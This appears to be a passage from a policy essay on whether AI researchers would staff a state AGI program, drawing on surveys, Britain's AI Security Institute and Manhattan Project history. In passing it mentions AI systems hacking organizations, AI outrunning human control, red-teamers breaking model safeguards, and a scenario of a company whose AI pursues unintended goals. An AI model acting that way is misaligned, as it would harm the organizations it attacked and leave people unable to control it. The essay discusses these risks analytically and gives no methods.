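No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asks AI researchers about working for the state. Two recent surveys on related questions polled the public instead. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about military AI. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 American adults. In it, 47 percent thought the government was overreaching by penalizing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and 29 percent thought the penalties were necessary for national security.

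The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* covers a survey that closed on 15 July 2026. Its respondents included many serving government officials, who would be more likely to run a state program than to do its research. Military Times' *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026) covers a survey of 11,083 federal employees. More than 95 percent said it was important that their work contribute to the public good, yet the government as a whole scored only 32 out of 100 for engagement and satisfaction. These employees had already chosen government and stayed through a year of heavy job cuts, so their answers are weak evidence of whether outsiders would join. Researchers might still hear about the low morale from friends in government.

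In 2020, a question about Pentagon AI made respondents think of drones and image recognition, and they could easily work in AI without encountering either. By 2026, the leading labs were negotiating with the Pentagon over their main products, and Fortune (2026) reported that several Google employees had publicly criticized their company's deal. The old surveys cannot show whether views have since hardened on both sides or softened with familiarity.

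### Who answered, and whether they meant it

Chance alone gives CSET's 38 percent a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The larger problem is the 96 percent who did not answer. If people who liked the Pentagon were more likely to reply, the survey overstates willingness, and the size of the error depends on how much more likely they were:

true odds = observed odds / R

Among respondents, 38 percent were positive, so the observed odds of being positive were 0.38/0.62, or 0.61. If positive people were twice as likely as others to reply, the true odds would be half that, 0.31, and only 23 percent of the whole group would be positive. If they were half as likely to reply, the true figure would be 55 percent. With a response rate of 4 percent, a small difference in behavior is enough to make one group twice as likely to reply, such as 6 people in 100 replying from one group and 3 in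 100 from the other.

Aiken and colleagues looked for signs of such bias. Removing defense and security from the description in the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, and respondents matched the people invited on location and company size. Neither check shows whether the people who didn't respond held similar attitudes. About 7 percent of the people contacted opted out, more than the share who answered. One result hints that the survey overstates positive attitudes. In the survey, 31 percent of respondents trusted the government to do what is right most or all of the time, compared with 17 percent of Americans in a 2019 Pew survey, and the respondents who trusted the government were more positive. However, the gap might exist because well-paid professionals trust the government more than Americans overall do.

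Zhang and colleagues had a higher response rate and looked up non-respondents' careers. Respondents were more likely to be PhD students or academics, and their published work was less influential, with an average h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) of 14, compared with 20 for non-respondents. The survey therefore underrepresents the senior researchers a state program would most want.

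Surveys of intentions are also prone to error because respondents don't have to act on their answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization worked on lethal autonomous weapons. When Google took on Project Maven, thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, but only several resigned. The cases are not strictly comparable, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and threatening to resign is easier than resigning, but people probably overstate how readily they would leave. They may also overstate how readily they would join, since answering "somewhat willing" doesn't commit them to a background check or a move to another city. Records of actual job changes would be better evidence. *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023) examined the mobility of technical workers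 and whether the defense sector can compete for them, but it covered computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, a far larger group than frontier AI researchers.

### The job that nobody described

Even with honest answers from a full sample, CSET's experiment could not settle whether AI researchers would join a state AGI program. It described a contract that the respondent's own company might win, so a willing respondent would keep the same employer, salary and shares. This resembles only one of the three forms a state program could take, companies working under state orders, and it omits the vetting and secure sites that might come with such orders.

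The surveys are therefore evidence of whether V is above zero, but hardly any evidence of how far above. At equal pay, anyone with a positive V would take the state job over the lab job. To accept government pay, the less wealthy researcher in the invented example needed a V of 1.65. A neutral respondent, with a V of about zero, would refuse, and so would many who were mildly positive. The 38 percent therefore greatly overestimates how many would move to a government lab at government pay.

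The surveys also included no questions about AGI, which could make researchers more or less willing to work for the state. A researcher who finds defense work dull might want to join the most important project in the field, while one who is happy to improve logistics software might not want the state to own a system smarter than its citizens.

A new survey could fix much of this by describing a specific job and randomly varying its salary, length of service and clearance requirement. It would need many more respondents than CSET had. Only 1.2 percent of the 5,000 researchers in the invented labor market would join, so a survey of 160 people would include about two of them on average.

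## Patriotism and public service

When CSET asked AI workers in 2020 why someone might take on a Pentagon project, just under half chose civic duty from a list of reasons. That answer could cover three motives, which recruiters often treat as one. A researcher may love the country and want it to be strong. Others may want to serve the public, and care little whether that public is American or British. Still others may care about a particular mission, such as preventing an AI catastrophe, and be willing to pursue it wherever it seems most likely to succeed.

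Many people feel all three motives, but the motives can lead to different decisions when a program changes. If the government switched a program from medicine to weapons, a patriot might accept that the country needed weapons more, while someone who had joined to cure diseases would probably leave.

After Harvard, the American Xander Davies chose Britain's AI Security Institute over a tech job in San Francisco, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind in August 2026 for the non-profit METR, turning down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*. Love of Britain can hardly explain Davies's choice, and Engels's move involved no state. This matters for a state AGI program because only patriotism, of the three motives, ties a person to it.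 Foreign institutes, non-profits and the labs' own safety teams can compete for people driven by the other two.

### Public service motivation

Researchers in public administration measure public service motivation, a disposition to value work for its benefit to the public. James Perry and Lois Wise, who introduced the concept in 1990, predicted that people with more of it would be more likely to seek government jobs, and that agencies with many such people would rely less on money to get good work from them. Ritz, Vandenabeele and Vogel conclude in *Public Service Motivation and Individual Job Performance* that governments need to find and promote people who are not motivated mainly by pay, because it is increasingly hard to keep strong performers through pay alone.

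Psychologists measure public service motivation with a questionnaire on which people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. QIC-WD's *Umbrella Summary*, written for child welfare agencies, recommends a 2013 scale by Kim and colleagues and lists commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice among its components. The scale does not measure love of country or attachment to a particular project.

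Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, differ on whether public service motivation makes people less inclined to leave their jobs. Awan, Bel and Esteve found that it has a real effect on job satisfaction, performance, commitment to the organization and willingness to help beyond one's duties, but not on the intention to leave. Another meta-analysis, *Public Service Motivation*, does find that people with more of it are less inclined to leave. Guan, Homberg and colleagues, who pooled 52 samples covering 80,486 people, offer a possible explanation, which is that the motivation affects the intention to leave more through the match between person and job than through commitment to the organization. If that is right, a strong wish to serve keeps people in jobs that satisfy it but may do little to keep them in other jobs.

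Most of these studies concern intentions. QIC-WD reports that high scorers tend to have longer tenure but considers the link to actual turnover unknown.

The evidence on who chooses government work is less settled. High scorers seem to find government employers more attractive, but it is unclear how much of this is due to other benefits of government jobs, such as security. Surveys of serving officials don't resolve this, because the work itself may have changed their scores. Hardly anyone in these studies had to turn down a few million dollars to work in government. The disposition surely raises V, but nobody knows whether it does so enough to bring in the less wealthy researcher in the invented example.

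### The AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is the best test so far of whether a government can hire AI researchers away from much higher-paying jobs. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and advertised posts at £85,000 to £135,000, while the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. The Stack doubted at the time that talk of "mission" would be enough to poach people from industry.

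The appeal of public service was enough to draw some people to the AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's chief technology officer and then, in September 2026, its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff from industry, academic and non-profit labs.

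Staff below the senior leaders earned up to £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the ceiling of the American General Schedule. The Indian Express reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and that some called their time there a "tour of duty". It does not give a number, which could be well under 100 because staff also came from universities and intelligence agencies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made the clearest sacrifice, though he is an investor rather than a researcher. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion.

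Irving explained his move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI, that market forces kept pushing labs toward speed, and that governments could help the labs coordinate. He expected to matter more in work close to policy than on a lab's safety team, because senior technical people were especially scarce there. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. None of his reasons involve Britain as a country. The essay is a recruiting piece that ends with an invitation to apply, and someone who regretted the move would not have written it.

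The institute does not seem to have published a turnover rate, which would be the best check on such accounts. In October 2026 it invited expressions of interest in the post of research director on its job board, so that post may have been changing hands. Tours of duty make turnover normal in any case. If technical staff stayed two years on average, an institute of 100 would have to replace 50 of them every year. A state program of 400 people on three-year terms would need about 130 recruits a year, and after the first enthusiasts had served, it would be recruiting from people who had already chosen not to join.

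Another British unit did worse at recruiting. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds tools to save the civil service money, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, mainly because it hired slowly, and had 46 of the 70 promised staff in June. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025) takes these figures from the Financial Times. Both units recruited in the same country for the same government department, so neither patriotism nor a general wish to serve would explain the difference. Preventing catastrophe may be a better draw than saving money. The institute may also have had more freedom over pay and hiring.

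The institute's counterpart in the United States had much the same mission and a much smaller budget, and the mission evidently hasn't been enough to recruit the staff the center needs. In April 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety (Axios, *Biden administration taps top AI talent*, 2024). It has been renamed twice, and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it was hard to recruit model testers who could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the center needed money to bring people in for "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The center's parent agency is allowed to skip the usual hiring steps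 for these jobs because of a "severe shortage of candidates", according to CAISI's notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*.

Testing models is also a different job from building AGI. The duties in the CAISI notice are evaluating American and foreign systems, tracking competition and briefing officials, and they don't require the ability to train a model, which an AGI program would need. The British record is therefore probably too encouraging a guide to how well such a program could recruit. Irving wrote that safety work inside a lab both improves safety and speeds up AI, that he found this uneasy to live with day to day, and that it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall. A state AGI program would bring back that unease, since its purpose would be to speed up AI. Other researchers enjoy building the most capable models and would find testing them dull.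 The institute's record doesn't show whether a mission could attract them.

### How a mission draws people, and how it fails

A mission raises V only if researchers can see how their own task serves the goal. At the institute, few steps separate the two. Davies's team breaks a model's safeguards and tells the company, which tries to fix them. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Few lab researchers see their work reach a head of government so directly.

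The link depends on access to models, which the institute cannot compel. Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release in September 2026. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models until American officials had tested them. ITPro could not get the companies to confirm this for its article *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. A state AGI program would have its own models, but secrecy could still break the link, because a researcher who sees only one part of the work may not be able to tell what it is for.

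Researchers also have to trust the institution, because they accept lower pay for the sake of work it has yet to do, and a government can change its goal after they arrive. In February 2025 a minister renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*). Anyone who had joined to work on bias no longer had a reason to be there, though the change made little difference to staff who had come to prevent catastrophes.

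In July 2025 the technology secretary proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, shift its focus to defence and national security, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Environmental sustainability and health had been two of its three priorities. DIGIT reports that two co-directors left that month, and that staff complained in a letter that their leaders had taken no meaningful action on earlier complaints. The minister's intervention does not fully explain the institute's troubles, since the chief technology officer had already left in May and the institute was cutting staff anyway. But the institute's formal status as an independent charity did not stop a minister from redirecting it. In the United States, CAISI has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its reports on models,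 according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Colleagues also attract researchers. Irving praises his at length, and one AI Security Institute advert promises "mission-driven" teammates, including alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. A respected early hire therefore helps attract others, in addition to the work he or she does. Departures can likewise lead to more departures, because each one makes the place less attractive to those who remain. Ordinary civil service practice can also be an obstacle. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions rigid promotion structures, and warns that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

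A strong mission can also wear people out. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff were on sick leave for stress, and that tight testing schedules and worry about the technology had lowered morale. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* reports that a former employee told the paper that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. A state program that recruited people by claiming the nation's survival depended on it would run the same risk, probably with longer hours and fewer people to talk to outside the program.

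### One country, many nationalities

Patriotism is a limited draw because the people who can build frontier models come from many countries. The Institute for Law & AI describes non-citizens as a significant portion of the AI experts in America, and clearance rules would shut most of them out of secret work. Even if those rules were waived, an appeal to American patriotism would offer little to a Canadian or Indian researcher in San Francisco, though they might respond to a mission, as Davies did in London.

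Government action can turn foreign researchers' indifference into distrust. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls that temporarily barred all foreign nationals, including employees of American AI companies, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Researchers who have lost access to models at work because of their nationality have reason to doubt that a national program would treat them as full members.

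Immigrants can be fervent patriots, and refugees from Europe were among the leading physicists at Los Alamos. But many of them had fled the enemy the bomb was meant to forestall, so their commitment to the mission didn't depend on how they felt about America.

### Whether an emergency changes the answer

Some of these limits might matter less in a declared emergency, when the need would be concrete, colleagues would be going too, and employers would find it awkward to refuse to lend their staff. The Institute for Law & AI treats finding experts in a crisis as a fundamentally different task from permanent hiring. It proposes a national reserve corps of AI specialists whom the government would vet in advance and call up for short stints, with job protections like those of military reservists. The proposal is meant for responding to attacks and runaway AI systems, not for building AGI.

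Short service also costs the researcher less. In the invented example, the researcher with $0.5 million saved needed V above 1.65 to serve three years. For three months, the comparison is between $1 million and $0.56 million, and the required V falls to 0.58. That makes joining easier only if much of the satisfaction comes from having served at all. If satisfaction builds up month by month, three months provide a twelfth as much as three years, and the shorter term is harder to fill. An AGI program would in any case need most of its people for years.

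The counterargument to the emergency view is that trust in government still decides who responds in an emergency. In CSET's survey, a greater foreign threat would have swayed mostly people who already liked Pentagon work. People who distrust a government may also doubt that the emergency it declares is real. Engels and another DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, both cited AI systems hacking organizations when explaining in September 2026 why they had left. Engels went to a non-profit, and Chughtai said he would help more people work on reducing the risk. They are only two people, and no government had declared an emergency or asked for their help.

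Emergencies can raise trust in government. Americans' trust in their government jumped after the attacks of September 2001, then fell back over the next year or so. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that clearance for the most sensitive work takes six months to over a year, so a program that began vetting volunteers on the day of a crisis might admit many of them after their trust had faded. The program could vet people before a crisis, but those who volunteer for a background investigation then are mostly people who already trust the government.

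## Fear that a rival state will get there first

People can fear a rival state without being patriotic. Patriotism and public service motivation are dispositions, but this fear also depends on claims about the world. A researcher who stops believing one of those claims loses this reason to join.

### The argument

The case for joining a state AGI program out of fear needs four claims:

- A rival state could build AGI soon and is trying to.
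- The first state to have AGI gains a decisive advantage.
- The researcher's own state would use that advantage less badly than the rival.
- The researcher's work makes it more likely that his or her own state is first.

A program also does some harm by hurrying the technology along, whether or not a rival is trying. Roughly, then, the argument works only if

q × k × w × d > h

- q is the probability that a rival is able and trying.
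- k is the probability that being first is decisive.
- w is how much worse a decisive victory for the rival would be than one for the researcher's own state.
- d is how much the program lowers the rival's chance of being first, if the rival is trying.
- h is the harm from the hurry, in the same units as w.

The terms are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the left side is zero. Suppose q and k are both 0.5 and the program cuts the rival's chance of being first by 10 percentage points. The left side is then 0.025 × w, so a victory for the rival has to be more than 40 times as bad as the hurry. Anyone who thought of the rival as another Hitler would probably accept that. If q falls to 0.05, the victory has to be more than 400 times as bad.

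The fear that a rival state will get there first rests on separate claims, any of which could be false. A rival may have the knowledge to build AGI but lack the resources or the will. Being first may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Harris and Harris think a national project should aim to build AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilize its strategic position, but say these would be useless if the AI behaved unpredictably.

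Researchers can believe their own state should get there first without trusting it much, as long as they trust the rival less. Many of the machine learning researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 would probably accept this claim, since they trusted the American government little and the Chinese government less. They might reconsider if the state changed its target after they had joined.

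Fear of China gives lab staff a reason to join a state program only to the extent that the program would beat China more reliably than their lab would, and this is the hardest part of the argument to establish. A physicist who feared a German bomb in 1942 could do little about it outside the government's project, because no company was building a bomb. An AI researcher who fears China can stay at an American lab and keep their shares. Aschenbrenner argues that the labs cannot keep their secrets, so their staff's work helps China too. But Harris and Harris also found security gaps that would let a competent adversary compromise a national project.

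### The German bomb

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. It warned that a new kind of bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years, so he was not eager for such a weapon.

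Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that an atomic bomb could be small enough to build. In their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940, they wrote that quite possibly nobody in Germany had yet had the idea. They still recommended starting production as soon as possible, because no shelter would protect people from such a bomb and the best reply was to threaten to use one in return. They were unsure whether Germany would get the bomb, but thought the harm would be enormous if it did.

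The fear peaked in the United States in mid-1942. On 22 June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no access to intelligence about Germany and was asking for a faster American program. That same month, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash program. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

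The Allies took more than two years to learn this. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German effort was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this until someone had accounted for the reports of German uranium supplies. He had a point, since a secret program could exist without the Allies detecting it.

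The Alsos mission settled the question by following the Allied armies and seizing laboratories, papers and scientists. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its agents found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Germany's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023) quotes top secret assessments that the enemy had made "practically no progress". Samuel Goudsmit, who led the mission's scientists, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the remaining uranium and scientists.

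### Rotblat and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British group. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had decided the only way to stop Germany from using an atomic bomb was to have one and threaten to retaliate, and that he never envisaged using it (quoted in Miller 2005, *leaving manhatten project*). *Rotblat Account* contains a longer extract from the essay.

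In March 1944 Groves remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat was shocked. The length of time the Americans were taking also made a German bomb seem less likely to him. But he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he kept working unhappily, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave.

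The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that it was mostly invented, although he had broken a security rule by visiting someone in Santa Fe. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat's official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

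Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on these grounds. He writes that many others had joined mainly because of Germany, but most often stayed because they were curious whether the theory would prove right. They thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He says that all these scientists were a minority, and that most of their colleagues had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

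His account is one man's recollection after 40 years, and his biographer has discussed other factors that may have led him to leave. Still, it suggests that fear explains why people join much better than why they stay. A small chance of a Nazi bomb was enough to make scientists join, even on thin evidence. By the time the evidence pointed against a Nazi bomb, they also had colleagues, a fascinating problem and careers that depended on the project. A program that recruits through fear may therefore keep most of its people when the threat fades.

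That offers only limited reassurance, because the continuing war with Japan gave staff another reason to stay, and many leading physicists returned to universities soon after it ended. Some who stayed also objected to how the bomb might be used. In July 1945 Szilárd, who had done much to start the project, organized a petition, signed by seventy scientists, against using the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused to surrender. An AGI program whose recruits concluded that no rival was close might likewise keep its staff but face petitions and leaks.

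Rotblat's case doesn't show how much pay people will give up out of fear. A better example is Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. He joined RAND in the late 1950s, convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and told a former adviser that he would gladly work there without pay (Belfield 2022, *Are you really in a race?*). This was easy to say, because his starting salary was as high as any his father had ever earned. But he and a colleague also declined RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Fear can thus affect both sides of the joining condition, by raising V and by making distant money seem less valuable to people who doubt they will live to spend it.

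### How far behind China is

Anyone making the same appeal today would have to say how close China is to AGI. Nobody can measure that directly, so commentators compare the models each country has released, and their conclusions vary widely.

- In the spring, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed". Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March.
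- CAISI, the American government's model tester, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with the index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed fairly steady.
- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
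- A Chinese state newspaper reported a gap of around 3 percent in October, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
- By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The article puts the gap at up to nine months, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September.

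Some of the movement is real. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). But the choice of test also matters, because two models that answer nearly every question on an easy test look almost equal, and a harder test can separate them. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn, and some of the tests it added put Chinese models slightly further behind. The time lag in months is probably more useful for judging a race, though it still depends on the test.

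A nine-month lead matters only if AI soon begins to improve itself very quickly, in which case it could be decisive. If progress stays gradual, the trailing state will have the same capability within a year.

American agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on it. If the agencies are right, part of China's progress comes from America's, and a faster American program would speed up China's too unless it kept its models closed. Distillation alone cannot put a country in first place, because it needs a better model to copy. China would need its own advances to lead, and Tom's Hardware reports that American restrictions on chips are making those harder. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than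 any single lab*, Gul (2026) gives a reason for caution about the American lead, which is that the United States has three frontier labs and China has a changing group of dozens.

These figures also cover companies and their released models, so they are weak evidence about whether the Chinese state is running a crash program, which q depends on. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which is some evidence against a secret national program, but the state could run a closed effort alongside them.

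### Who says there is a race

Officials often invoke the race. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called it "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. When Jay Clayton took charge of the Super Intelligence Force, he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Two weeks later he told CNBC that Russia, Iran and North Korea were competitors as well as China, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports. None of those three has a model near the frontier, so adding them makes the threat sound larger but does little to persuade a skeptical researcher.

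Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to be decisive in war and thinks China has a clear path to competing once it takes AGI seriously. His argument does not depend on China already racing. He also wants a comfortable lead so that the winner has time to be careful.

Several writers dispute the framing. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course and that the government needs time to deal with AI's dangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article draws on the work of AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and lead its rivals to chase something nobody has. That warning applies more to military demonstrations than to downloadable models, which outsiders can test.

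Belfield makes the more serious objection that a state program would itself start the race. If the rival is not sprinting, he argues, a national sprint mainly makes a dangerous technology arrive sooner, and the people who joined may come to see it as the greatest mistake of their careers. In the formula, this means the program can raise q. Chessen and Martell's worry that secret, military AGI would provoke China is a version of the same point.

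A rival may need little provocation, as Belfield's example from the 1970s shows. The United States had ended its biological weapons program, but Soviet leaders assumed that it was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons and, at least partly in response, built the largest biological weapons program in history. If an abandoned program could have that effect, one that American officials openly compare to the Manhattan Project could alarm Beijing. A rival can also steal a program's work. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped their country catch up within four years of the war.

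One reply is that American and Chinese companies already race each other month by month, and would continue to do so even if a government stayed out. This is largely right about speed, but a state program would also involve armies and intelligence services, which companies do not command.

Another reply came from a commenter on Belfield's essay, who accused him of hindsight bias because nobody in 1942 could know that Germany had given up, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was possible. Belfield agreed that the physicists were arguably right to begin, but he was troubled that the work continued after accurate information arrived. He also acknowledges that states have underestimated rivals, as in the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb.

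The reply about uncertainty is the harder of the two to answer. But a researcher could accept that it justifies preparing for a rival and still want the program to be small or ready to stop. The reply also doesn't help a program recruit skeptics, since a greater foreign threat would have swayed few of the people in CSET's survey who disliked Pentagon work.

### Checking the threat

Recruits who join out of fear need to know whether the threat is real, but secrecy makes this hard to find out. Before joining, they have no clearance and must rely on officials who want to recruit them. Afterwards, they may see only the information their own task requires, and a chemist or chip designer has no obvious need for intelligence about a foreign program.

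During the Manhattan Project, military intelligence officers were not allowed to know anything about atomic energy, so they could not have judged German progress, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). Groves's organization therefore had to run its own intelligence mission, which meant that the people assessing the German threat worked for the man whose project that threat justified.

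Secrecy can also stop someone who learns the truth about a rival's program from telling others. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Ellsberg, quoted by Belfield, writes that the authorities threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him from inspiring others.

Access to secret documents does not reliably correct this fear. Ellsberg had high clearances, and the estimates he read predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, against about 40 American ones. The government classified it above top secret, so most people who had believed the Soviets were ahead could not read it. Ellsberg concluded that his clearances had misled him, because secret intelligence had seemed more trustworthy than it was.

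AI researchers can download Chinese models and test them, whereas nobody at Los Alamos could inspect a German reactor. Belfield suggests that outsiders might also track signs such as the location of computing power, government spending, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. An American program would stop its own researchers from publishing too, and Chinese analysts could read their silence as proof of a sprint toward AGI.

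A program could have outsiders with clearances assess the rival every year and tell all staff the conclusion without revealing the sources. It would have to accept that some staff might leave if the rival turned out to be behind. Recruits could also decide before they join what finding would make them leave. Many of Rotblat's colleagues put off the moral question until after the Trinity test, which took place three weeks before Hiroshima.

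## Whether safety-minded researchers should join

A researcher who joins a state program out of fear of China can leave if China turns out to be far behind. Safety-minded researchers, who choose jobs in large part to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, face a harder decision. They think AGI could end in disaster whichever state builds it, so they have to judge whether joining a program would make disaster less likely.

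### What lab staff asked for in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, employees of frontier labs warned that once AI can do AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

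On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Townhall reports that the total later passed 1,300. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a count by Andrew Trask in which signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers is probably higher. But most people risked little by signing, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within about a day, so the signatures are weak evidence that anyone would change jobs over the issue.

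The signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also disagree about whether the world will need one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent, while another OpenAI signer said he was not in favor of stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, thought the wording played down the danger. He objected that security measures would be useless once AI systems began improving themselves. In thezvi's view, getting so many people to sign required milder wording.

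None of this is a request for a state AGI program. A program built to beat China would give the signers nearly the opposite of what they wanted, though one part of it might suit them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a government-run project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should have one. She proposes a separate project, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, to develop ways of checking that countries keep to a treaty limiting AI. The project's staff would need less strict clearances, because the technology is less sensitive, and could work with foreign partners. The signers could do there what they had asked of the government, without helping to build AGI.

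### Influence from inside

Safety-minded staff may be able to make a reckless employer somewhat safer. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that makes little effort to stop its AI from pursuing unintended goals (misalignment) but employs ten people who worry about this problem. Management would soon reverse any safeguard that was expensive or slowed people down, so the ten would stick to inexpensive ones that caused little delay. They could also collect evidence of danger and research ways to prevent misalignment. A hurried state program might well resemble this company.

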